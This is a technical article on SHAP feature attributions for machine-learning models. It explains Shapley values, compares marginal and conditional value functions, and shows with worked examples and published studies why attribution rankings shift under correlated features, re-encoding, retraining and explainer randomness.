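# Sensitivity of SHAP attributions to correlated features and to changes in data representation

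## Shapley values, SHAP and what it means to leave a feature out

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods, and a software library, for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. For a single prediction, a SHAP method gives each input feature a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. The difference is divided using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing explanation methods shared a common form, and proved that only Shapley values give explanations of that form certain desirable properties. They named the resulting numbers SHAP values.

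People mostly read SHAP values as a ranked list of reasons. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the refusal (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023, *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*). A list used for this purpose should be reasonably stable, but SHAP's lists can change when two features carry overlapping information, when someone retrains the model, when a numeric feature is binned or split into yes/no columns, and sometimes when only the explainer's random seed changes.

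### Dividing one prediction among its features

Suppose a bank's model estimates the average applicant's risk of default at 10 percent and one applicant's risk at 40 percent. The bank refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why. A feature attribution is the number an explanation method assigns to a feature as its contribution to one prediction, so the attributions here must together account for the difference of 30 percentage points. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the same kind of example, in which attributions show how much each feature influenced the decision about a specific applicant.

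In a linear model, a feature with coefficient $\beta_i$ contributes $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $\mu_i$ is the average value. Many models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees, which have no such coefficients. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) explains a mortality model with 6,765 trees. The Shapley value divides credit among features in a way that does not depend on the form of the model.

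It starts from a game: a set of players, and a rule that gives the earnings of every possible group of them. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate this with a company whose profit depends on which employees choose to work that day. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

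Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ players, $S$ is any group that does not include $i$, $|S|$ is the number of players in it, and $v(S)$ is what the group earns. The square bracket is what $i$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction in front is a weight. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are already there when $i$ arrives. The players before $i$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders and those after in $(n-|S|-1)!$, out of $n!$ orders in all. With three players, the empty group has weight 1/3, each group of one has 1/6, and the group of two has 1/3. The Shapley value is therefore the amount a player adds, averaged over all orders of arrival.

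In the loan example, the two players are the applicant's debt and short credit history. Suppose the risk estimate is 10 percent with neither feature known, 25 percent with only the debt known, 15 percent with only the history known, and 40 percent with both known. Debt adds 15 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second (from 15 to 40), so its Shapley value is the average, 20. History adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 10. Of the 30-point total increase, 10 points arise only when both features are known, and the averaging splits those points equally between them.

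Four properties of this division matter later. Efficiency means that the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, here 40 − 10 = 30. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same value. The null-player property means that a player who adds nothing to any group receives zero. Linearity means that if a game is a weighted sum of other games, each player's value in it is the same weighted sum of that player's values in those games. For a given game, the Shapley value is the only division with all four properties.

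Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation. The formula runs over $2^{n-1}$ groups for each of the $n$ features, and the mortality data of Lundberg and colleagues had 79 features, which makes about $3 \times 10^{23}$ groups per feature. Practical SHAP methods either sample the groups or use the structure of a particular type of model.

### Why a model needs a value function

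The loan example assumed that the model had a risk estimate "with only the debt known". Most models can't produce one, because they need a value for every input. The value function fills this gap by defining what the model is taken to output when only some of the features are known. In the loan game, $v(N)$ is the actual prediction and $v(\varnothing)$ is normally the average one, so these two numbers raise little difficulty. The other two, each with only one feature known, depend on the choice of value function.

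One option is to retrain the model on every subset of features, but the result describes many models rather than the one in use. Another is to replace each unknown feature with its value in a fixed reference row, such as a row of zeros or averages. SHAP methods more commonly average over many possible replacements, in one of two main ways. In both formulas, $x_S$ stands for the known features of the row to be explained, and capital letters stand for random draws.

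The marginal value function is

$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})].$$

It keeps the known features at their actual values and draws the others from the data without regard to the known ones. Shapley values from this game are marginal SHAP values; many papers call them interventional. The conditional value function is

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, draws the unknown features from their distribution among cases that share the known values. If a patient's weight is known but the body mass index is not, conditional SHAP uses only index values that are plausible at that weight, whereas marginal SHAP uses the index values of all patients.

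Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a two-feature game small enough to work by hand. Both features are 0 or 1, they are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. The model ignores the second feature: $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. For the input (1, 1), the two value functions give these games:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
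|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the value they assign to $x_2$ alone. Under the marginal rule, knowing $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ as uncertain as before, so $x_2$ adds nothing in either order, and the attributions are 1/2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Under the conditional rule, knowing that $x_2$ is 1 tells us that $x_1$ is also 1. Whichever feature comes first therefore adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/4.

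The second result is consistent with the null-player property, even though a feature that the model never uses receives an attribution of 1/4. In the conditional game, $x_2$ is not a null player, because knowing it raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. The Shapley properties hold for the game, and how far they also hold for the model depends on the value function. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof therefore leaves the choice of value function open, and researchers disagree about which one is right.

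When the features are independent, the conditional and marginal distributions give the same attributions, because the known features carry no information about the unknown ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues checked this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), using the linear model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ with three independent features of mean zero. For the input (1, 1, 1), both versions give attributions of 1, 2 and 3. Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation but found it hard to compute, so they assumed independence and used the marginal expectation instead.

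The conditional expectation is harder to estimate than the marginal one, which needs only a set of rows to copy values from. Estimating the conditional expectation requires rows that match the known features, and there may be almost none. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a height of 5.879 feet. So few people have exactly that height that the average may include only the person whose prediction is being explained. Conditional SHAP values therefore usually require a separate model of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that model affect the attributions.

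### What the algorithms compute

KernelSHAP works with any model. It switches different sets of features on and off, records $v(S)$ for each set, and fits a linear regression of the recorded values on the switches. The coefficients are the attributions. They equal the Shapley values because of the weight that each set receives in the regression,

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

With four features, a set of one or three has weight 1/4 and a set of two has weight 1/8. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up exactly. With few features, the algorithm can go through every set. According to the *Kernel SHAP* documentation for the R package kernelshap, the results are exact for up to eight features, given the chosen background data. Beyond that, the method samples sets, so two runs can differ. In its usual form, KernelSHAP fills in unknown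 features by the marginal rule.

Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal SHAP values for tree ensembles exactly, without sampling feature sets. It compares the row being explained with one row of data at a time. When the two rows take different branches at a split, the algorithm follows both and uses the leaves below to calculate the credit for the feature at that split. It then averages over the comparison rows and, by linearity, sums over the trees. The running time grows in proportion to the number of comparison rows. Lundberg and colleagues used 200.

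Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't use comparison rows. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the feature's value. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages their outputs, weighting each by the share of training rows that went that way. For example, if a tree has a single split on income, and 70 percent of the training rows ended in a leaf with output 10 and 30 percent in a leaf with output 40, the output with income unknown is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19. Lundberg and colleagues meant this as a fast approximation of the conditional expectation, but Filom and colleagues show that it defines a separate game, which estimates neither the conditional nor the marginal game even on very large datasets.

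A user can switch between the two tree algorithms without noticing. According to the SHAP library's current documentation, the default setting for tree models, "auto", selects the interventional algorithm if the user supplies a dataset for filling in features and the path-dependent one otherwise. The unit of the attributions also depends on the settings. For a classifier from XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, the attributions add up by default to the log-odds of the prediction, not its probability.

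SHAP fills in unknown features with values from a set of rows called the background data. This set can be the whole training set, a single reference row, or a k-means summary, which replaces many rows with a few typical ones. For interventional TreeSHAP, the library's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. Using more rows takes longer but gives a steadier estimate, because the mean squared error typically falls in inverse proportion to the number of rows.

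Besides reducing noise, background data set the baseline against which SHAP measures each feature's contribution. Suppose a linear credit score rises by 0.5 points for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns 50,000 dollars. If the background data are all applicants, with an average income of 40,000, income contributes +5 points. If they are only the approved applicants, with an average of 60,000, it contributes −5. Both figures are correct, but they compare the applicant with different groups. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat the background distribution as part of what SHAP estimates. On that view, replacing the full training data with a k-means summary somewhat changes the quantity being estimated.

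### From single predictions to a ranking

Ordering the features of one prediction by the absolute size of their attributions gives a local importance ranking. For a global ranking, the usual procedure computes attributions for many rows and averages their absolute values:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \bigl|\phi_j(x^{(k)})\bigr|,$$

where $m$ is the number of rows and $\phi_j(x^{(k)})$ is the attribution of feature $j$ in row $k$. Without the absolute values, a feature that raises half of the predictions and lowers the other half by the same amount would come out at zero.

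The average reflects both how strong an effect is and how common it is. A feature that shifts each of 100 predictions by 0.1 has a global importance of 0.1. A feature that shifts one prediction by 5 and does not affect the other 99 has a global importance of 0.05 and ranks lower, although it may decide the outcome for that one person. In their mortality data, Lundberg and colleagues found many medical measurements with little global importance but a large effect on a few individuals. A global ranking can therefore be stable while local rankings are unstable, so studies that measure only one of the two can reach different conclusions about the same model.

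### Four changes that go by the name of instability

Reports that SHAP is unstable can refer to four quite different events.

Changing the value function changes what the attributions measure, even when the model and the explained row stay the same. An analyst might switch from marginal to conditional SHAP values, or from a background of all applicants to one of approved applicants. The resulting change in the attributions is not due to chance. In the game of Janzing and colleagues, they always move from 1/2 and 0 to 1/4 and 1/4.

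Retraining with a new random seed or a new sample of training rows can produce a model that predicts about equally well but uses the features differently. The existence of many such models is known as the Rashomon effect. Two sets of attributions may then disagree because the two models work differently, and each set may describe its own model accurately.

Re-encoding changes how a quantity is written as model input. Chen and colleagues' survey gives a small example, a linear model of height, weight and gender with a reference row of zeros. If the code for "male" is 0, gender receives an attribution of 0 for a male subject. If the code is 1, and the coefficients change so that every prediction stays the same, gender receives −10. The discrepancy disappears when the average is the reference. In practice, changing the encoding usually also means training a new model. To separate the effects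 of these two changes, an experimenter needs a frozen model, one whose parameters stay fixed while its inputs or the explainer change.

Rerunning the explainer is the least expected source of change. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant who is rejected by a credit model. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. A second run, with the same model and input, ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest instead. The difference comes from random sampling. A new random draw of background rows also changes the value function slightly, but it counts as a rerun because the analyst still intends to compare against the same population. The noise floor is the amount that attributions change between reruns when nothing else is altered. A difference between two models or two encodings is hard to interpret unless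 it is clearly larger than the noise floor. To compare the effects of training and background sampling, Hwang and colleagues give each its own random seed and vary one seed while holding the other fixed.

### Measuring how much a ranking has changed

Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. If no features tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s positions in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. It gives no extra weight to the top of the list. With five features, swapping the first and second gives 0.9, and so does swapping the fourth and fifth. With 50 features, swapping the first and second leaves the correlation at 0.9999, though a loan applicant would now hear a different main reason.

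Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that two rankings have in common. Alice's two explanations have a top-3 overlap of zero. Some papers instead report the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. Two top-3 lists that share two features have an overlap of 2/3 but a Jaccard distance of 1/2, so figures from papers that use different measures need to be converted before they are compared. Neither measure depends on the order of features within the top $k$.

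The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which a particular ordering changes. Usually this means that a different feature ranks first, but it can also mean that two named features trade places. Hwang and colleagues compute the first kind over all pairs of runs, which affects how to interpret the rate. For example, if four of five runs put debt first and one puts income first, four of the ten pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 40 percent even though 80 percent of the runs have the same leading feature.

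## How correlated features share credit under the two kinds of SHAP value

In the previous section's game with two identical features, conditional SHAP gave half the credit to a feature that the model ignores. A linear model with two features shows how the split depends on the strength of the correlation.

### Two correlated features in a linear model

A simple example is the model $f(x_1, x_2) = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, where both features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. The average prediction is therefore 0. Given $x_1$, the expected value of $x_2$ is $r x_1$, which is 1.8 when $r = 0.9$ and $x_1 = 2$.

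The marginal value function ignores this shift and leaves the unknown feature at its average of 0. The conditional value function includes it, which gives these two games:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | $b_1x_1$ | $b_1x_1 + r b_2x_1$ |
| $x_2$ only | $b_2x_2$ | $b_2x_2 + r b_1x_2$ |
| Both | $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ | $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ |

In the marginal game, $x_1$ adds $b_1x_1$ in either order, so $\phi_1 = b_1x_1$. In the conditional game, it adds $b_1x_1 + r b_2x_1$ if it comes first and $b_1x_1 - r b_1x_2$ if it comes second. The average is

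$$\phi_1 = b_1x_1 + \frac{r}{2}\,(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2).$$

The value for $x_2$ is $b_2x_2$ minus the same correction, so the correlation moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. Rozenfeld (2024) gives the same formula in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*. Under this formula, each attribution depends on the other feature's value. When the features are independent, each attribution depends only on that feature's own distance from its mean, as *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows in a Gaussian example.

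Now let $b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = 0$ and $r = 0.9$, and let both features equal 2. The prediction is 2, and the marginal values are 2 and 0. The conditional value of $x_1$ is 2 + 0.45 × (0 − 2) = 1.1, which leaves 0.9 for $x_2$. The model does not use $x_2$, yet $x_2$ gets 45 percent of the credit because the expected prediction given $x_2$ alone is already 1.8.

Researchers often say that conditional values share credit among correlated features, which is true for rows that follow the correlation. In a row that doesn't, such as one where $x_2$ is −1 instead of 2, the conditional values are 2.45 for $x_1$ and −0.45 for $x_2$. Someone who knew only $x_2$ would expect a prediction of −0.9, so $x_2$ gets a negative value even though it does not affect the prediction, and $x_1$ gets a value larger than the whole prediction.

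When the two features have the same value $x$, their conditional attributions differ by $(1-r)(b_1 - b_2)x$. At $r = 0.9$, this is a tenth of the difference between their marginal attributions. For example, if the coefficients are 1.5 and 0.5 and both features equal 2, the marginal values are 3 and 1, while the conditional values are 2.1 and 1.9. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues also found that attributions moved closer together when they added correlations between features in their model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$.

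### Credit for unused and duplicated features

Conditional SHAP values also gave credit to an unused feature in a study of real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so that feature's marginal value was zero. When the researchers computed conditional values with body mass index as a fifth feature, it received credit and the other four became relatively less important.

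Sundararajan and Najmi regard it as a defect that conditional SHAP can credit features the model does not use. They propose an axiom, Dummy, which extends the null-player property from the game to the model. They worry about fairness audits in which a bank has removed a sensitive feature from its model, but the explanation still gives that feature a substantial attribution. To test this, they fitted Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

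Correlation may not account for all of that credit. Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional expectation by averaging over the data rows that exactly match the known values. If every value in a row is unique, the first known feature singles out the row and receives the whole difference between the row's prediction and the average prediction. Averaging over all feature orders then gives every feature the same attribution, whether or not it is correlated with anything. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would produce this result. Their experiment therefore reflects both a property of conditional values and a weakness of this way of estimating them.

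Another of their examples needs no estimation, because the full distribution is known. The model is $100x_1 + x_2$, and the data consist of three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1. But when $x_1$ is 1, the same change lowers the conditional attribution of $x_2$ from about +16 to about −8. This happens because $x_2$ is 0 only when $x_1$ is 1, so in these data a zero indicates a high output. Someone using the attributions to judge how the model responds to $x_2$ would get the direction of the effect wrong.

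Duplicated features cause a different difficulty, which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) work out in general form in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. For the loan applicant in the previous section, debt received 20 points and credit history 10. Suppose the dataset also lists the debt in a second currency, and the game is conditional, so that knowing either debt column is as good as knowing both. History now comes before both debt columns in a third of the orders instead of half, and there it adds 5 points. In the other two thirds it comes after at least one debt column and adds 15. Its value rises to 11.7, while each debt column receives 9.2. Credit history now ranks first, although no prediction has changed.

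Marginal values do not have this problem if the model ignores the duplicate, because the duplicate then gets zero and the other features' values do not change. Conditional values depend on which columns count as players. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could report different values for a sensitive feature, depending on whether the auditors included a non-sensitive column that matches it perfectly.

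### Inputs that never occur

Marginal values give no credit to features the model doesn't use, because they break the correlations in the data, but this also means evaluating the model on unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that takes a person's age and whether they hold a driver's licence. To compute marginal values, SHAP combines one person's age with another's licence, and so evaluates the model on licensed drivers under 16. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Replacing the third feature alone almost always produces a row that violates this rule. The model was not trained on such rows, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but they still affect the attributions.

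The two-feature game of Janzing and colleagues shows how much can depend on them. Both features are 0 or 1 and always equal, and the model's output is 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). Call its output $p$ for the impossible input (1, 0) and $q$ for (0, 1). The marginal values for (1, 1) are then

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{p-q}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{p-q}{4}.$$

The model $f = x_1$ has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so its interventional SHAP values are 1/2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The nonlinear model $f = x_1x_2$ has $p = q = 0$, and its interventional values are 1/4 for each feature. A model with $p = 3$ and $q = 0$ has interventional values of 1 for $x_1$ and −1/2 for $x_2$. All three models have the same output on every row that can occur, and all three have conditional values of 1/4 for each feature.

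Ordinary modelling choices can have the same effect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, studies an outcome that follows a bent line. The feature $x_1$ is Gaussian, and $x_2$ is 1 when $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, which makes their correlation about 0.8. Let the slope be 1 below zero and 2 above it, so that $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$. A regression formula extends both straight lines into the impossible regions. A decision tree that splits first on $x_2$ continues horizontally there, and a tree that splits only on $x_1$ makes no use of $x_2$ at all. If the trees are fine enough, all three models make the same predictions on real rows. For $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, where the prediction is 4 and the average is 0.40, the marginal values are:

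| Model | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression formula | 3.30 | 0.30 |
| Tree that splits first on $x_2$ | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| Tree that uses only $x_1$ | 3.60 | 0 |

The share of $x_2$ ranges from nothing to a third. The conditional values are 3.00 and 0.60 for all three models.

In practice, the combinations are more often rare than impossible. Rozenfeld also examined about 680,000 French motor insurance records, in which drivers aged 18 to 23 tend to have a no-claims score near 100 and most drivers over 35 have one near 50. He compared ordinary marginal values with values computed using background data from drivers of the same age. Attributions for the no-claims score changed considerably, and the change depended on age. Attributions for the other features, which were only weakly correlated with age, stayed nearly the same. The problem in this dataset was therefore largely confined to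 age and the no-claims score, which were strongly correlated.

### The causal argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values by separating a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. In the world, age affects whether someone has a driver's licence. In the program, age and licence are separate entries, and a user can change one and leave the other as it is. An explanation of the program should describe what happens after such a change. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" means setting a variable by hand,

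$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})],$$

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. The equation holds whatever the causal relations among the real characteristics may be, because the only causal fact it needs is that the inputs determine the output. On this argument, Lundberg and Lee's use of the marginal expectation as a shortcut gave them the right quantity, and researchers who replaced it with better estimates of the conditional expectation made SHAP worse.

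Rozenfeld adds the objection that, with two features, the conditional SHAP value is the average of two causal accounts. In one, $x_1$ influences $x_2$ and gets credit for what it implies about $x_2$; in the other, the influence runs the opposite way. Correlation alone supports neither account, so Rozenfeld calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed and the extrapolation problem merely practical. The algebra is correct, but the objection applies only if the attributions are interpreted causally. A weather forecaster can use a falling barometer to predict rain without believing that the barometer causes it. If the causal relations are known, they can determine which kind of value to use. *Causal Shapley Values*, a 2020 paper on attributions that take a causal diagram as input, finds that its values equal the marginal ones when a common cause links two features and the conditional ones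 when each feature influences the other.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on simulated Gaussian data and smartphone sensor data, and marginal values came closer to the true attributions than conditional values did. However, they used linear models and defined the true attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the marginal SHAP value. The experiments therefore measure how far conditional values are from marginal ones and can't show which is right.

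### The case for keeping the correlations

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from the conditional definition because the conditional expectation is the best guess of the model's output, under squared error, for someone who knows only the features in $S$. Under this definition, KernelSHAP's assumption that features are independent is a source of error. They simulated data with three and ten features and compared KernelSHAP with several versions that model the dependence. With three Gaussian features and a linear model, all their versions were more accurate than KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten features from a skewed distribution and a boosted-tree model, the mean absolute error was 1.18 for both KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, and 0.20 for the best new version.

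Aas and colleagues took the conditional values as the truth in their simulations, so a method that estimates marginal values was bound to do badly when correlations were strong. The simulations by Janzing and colleagues have the opposite limitation. The results from Aas and colleagues still show which estimators work for someone who has already chosen conditional values, and how much marginal and conditional values can differ.

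The difference was also large in their real example, a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. KernelSHAP and the new method largely agreed on two features that were almost independent of the rest, but gave very different values for two that had many strong correlations. Aas and colleagues then added up the attributions within groups of correlated features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the new method lowered it most under KernelSHAP.

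*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) offers stronger evidence for conditional values, because some of its tests have a correct answer that can be known without using either formula. The data manifold is the set of feature combinations that can occur. One test used 10,000 generated points with 20 features each. For 99 percent of the points, all the features were noisy copies of the same hidden 0 or 1. For the rest, the outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. Marginal explanations failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often. Marginal explanations failed because they rely on splicing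 rows together, and a mixture of a row of zeros with a row of ones is itself an outlier, so the real outliers were compared with artificial ones.

In a second test, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict LSD use from ten yes/no questions about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of questions and calculated how much accuracy each question added on average. The original forest's conditional values matched these averages, so the conditional values indicated how well each question predicts LSD use. Path-dependent TreeSHAP roughly followed the marginal values instead.

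Their third test used census data on 49,000 people and a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. The researchers trained the network further, penalizing it whenever changing the sex field altered its output. The new network had the same accuracy and agreed with the old one on more than 98.5 percent of the data. Its average marginal value for sex over the dataset was zero, while the conditional values of the two networks were similar.

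Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal values can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. The zero is correct if the auditor wants to know whether the new network uses the sex field directly, since it makes almost no direct use of it. But the network can recover much of the same information from other fields, and its decisions are nearly the same as before. If the old decisions were unfair to women, most of the new ones are too, and an auditor who looked only at marginal values could miss this.

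### Explaining the model or the data

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of SHAP value a catch-22 because both have serious faults, and they conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance.

Chen and colleagues reply that each kind is meaningful when it fits the purpose: marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". They support this with one experiment for each case. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much more when they followed the marginal ranking. This was to be expected, because replacing a feature with its average in a linear model removes exactly its marginal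 value. The test still matches what a rejected applicant wants to know, if the applicant can change one feature without changing the others.

In the second experiment, on scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues took measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values gave some credit to the dropped genes, and ranking genes by these values identified more of the 40 true ones than ranking them by marginal values did. The researchers then got a similar improvement with marginal values by switching to Elastic Net, a regression method that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. At least for linear models, an analyst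 who wants correlated features to share credit can choose a model that spreads its coefficients over them and keep using marginal values, which are simpler.

More recent work has mostly kept this division. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, recommends marginal values for debugging a model and conditional values for measuring how well a feature predicts under the observed distribution. Marginal values may be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a variant that draws every unknown feature separately as the clearest. That variant creates more unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal SHAP, which preserves the correlations among the unknown features.

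Other researchers have looked for a compromise. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) considers both the model's output for an input and how probable that input is. The resulting attributions add up to a difference in the product of output and probability density, rather than a difference in predictions. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the marginal approach but restricts it to plausible inputs. In its experiments, the restricted values stayed stable when the researchers altered a model's behaviour in regions with little data, whereas ordinary marginal values changed. However, the restricted values described the causal effect of each input less accurately.

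According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools compute marginal values by default, although the SHAP library still needs the user to supply background data for tree models. Packages for conditional values exist, but the paper notes that they offer no confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional importance. The paper develops such intervals for global importance.

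Conditional values narrow the gap between correlated features, but *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that they cannot reliably rank two collinear features whose true effects are equal. The linear formula suggests why. For two features with the same value, the conditional gap is $1-r$ times the marginal gap and has the same sign, so if retraining moves the larger coefficient to the other feature, both rankings reverse.

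## Why retraining a model reorders its correlated features

Suppose that two features are exact copies, so that $x_1 = x_2$ in every row, and compare the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$. They make the same prediction for every row that can occur, so no test on real data can tell them apart. For a row in which both features equal 2, and with averages of 0, the attributions are:

| Model | Marginal $x_1$ | Marginal $x_2$ | Conditional $x_1$ | Conditional $x_2$ |
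|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $g = x_2$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both models fit the data equally well. If the first training run produces $f$ and the next produces $g$, the marginal ranking reverses while the prediction for every row that occurs stays the same. The conditional values don't change, because they depend only on those predictions. This is the simplest form of the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named in 2001.

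In real data, features are rarely exact copies of each other, and retraining a model usually changes some of its predictions. The practical question is how much the attributions can change when the predictions change only slightly.

### Small changes in predictions, large changes in attributions

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, studied this by treating SHAP as an operator, a rule that takes a model and returns its attributions for every row. The operator is stable if models that are close together always have attributions that are close together. Whether this is true depends on how one measures the distance between two models. The obvious choice is the typical difference between their predictions on real data,

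$$d(f,g) = \sqrt{E\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]}.$$

For conditional SHAP values, the researchers proved that

$$\sqrt{\sum_i E\bigl[(\phi_i^f(X)-\phi_i^g(X))^2\bigr]} \;\le\; d(f,g),$$

where $\phi_i^f$ is the attribution of feature $i$ under model $f$. If the predictions of two credit models typically differ by one percentage point, their conditional attributions, taken together, typically differ by no more than one point. The bound holds for any number of features and any correlation between them.

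Marginal values have no such guarantee. Two models at distance zero can have different marginal attributions, as $f$ and $g$ do. Even where that cannot happen, the attributions can be unstable, meaning that their difference can exceed any fixed multiple of $d(f,g)$. Roughly, this happens when splicing rows together produces some combinations of two features' values far more often than they occur in the data, with no upper limit on the ratio. Marginal values become stable if the distance also includes the models' differences on the spliced rows, but people don't normally test their models on those rows.

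In an example from Miroshnikov and colleagues, two features each equal the same standard normal variable plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The function $10(x_1 - x_2)$ is typically about 0.14 in size, because the two terms almost cancel. Its marginal attributions, $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$, are typically around 10 in size. Since SHAP values are linear in the model, adding this function to any model changes the predictions by about 0.14 and the two marginal attributions by about 10, in opposite directions. The conditional attributions change by at most 0.14 in total.

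The guarantee for conditional values keeps attributions close only when two models make similar predictions, and equally accurate models may not. Two credit models can each be right about 80 percent of applicants but wrong about different people. The distance between the models is then large, and their conditional attributions may differ widely. The guarantee also covers only exact conditional values, not estimates of them.

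### Why training leaves the division open

Linear regression shows why the training data may not determine how a model divides weight between two correlated features. Suppose both features have variance 1 and correlation $r$. Moving an amount $c$ of weight from $x_2$ to $x_1$ changes each prediction by $c(x_1 - x_2)$, and the average square of this change is $2c^2(1-r)$. For $c = 0.5$, this average is 0.5 when $r = 0$, 0.05 when $r = 0.9$ and 0.005 when $r = 0.99$. Moving weight between two highly correlated features therefore hardly changes the training error.

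Random differences between training samples can then determine the ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the smallest possible variance of the estimated difference between the two coefficients as $2\sigma^2/(n(1-r))$, where $n$ is the number of training rows, $r$ the correlation between the features, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. With 1,000 rows and $\sigma = 1$, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.045 for uncorrelated features and 0.45 at a correlation of 0.99. If the true coefficients are 1.1 and 0.9, a new sample would almost never reverse their order when the features are uncorrelated, but about a third of samples would at a correlation of 0.99.

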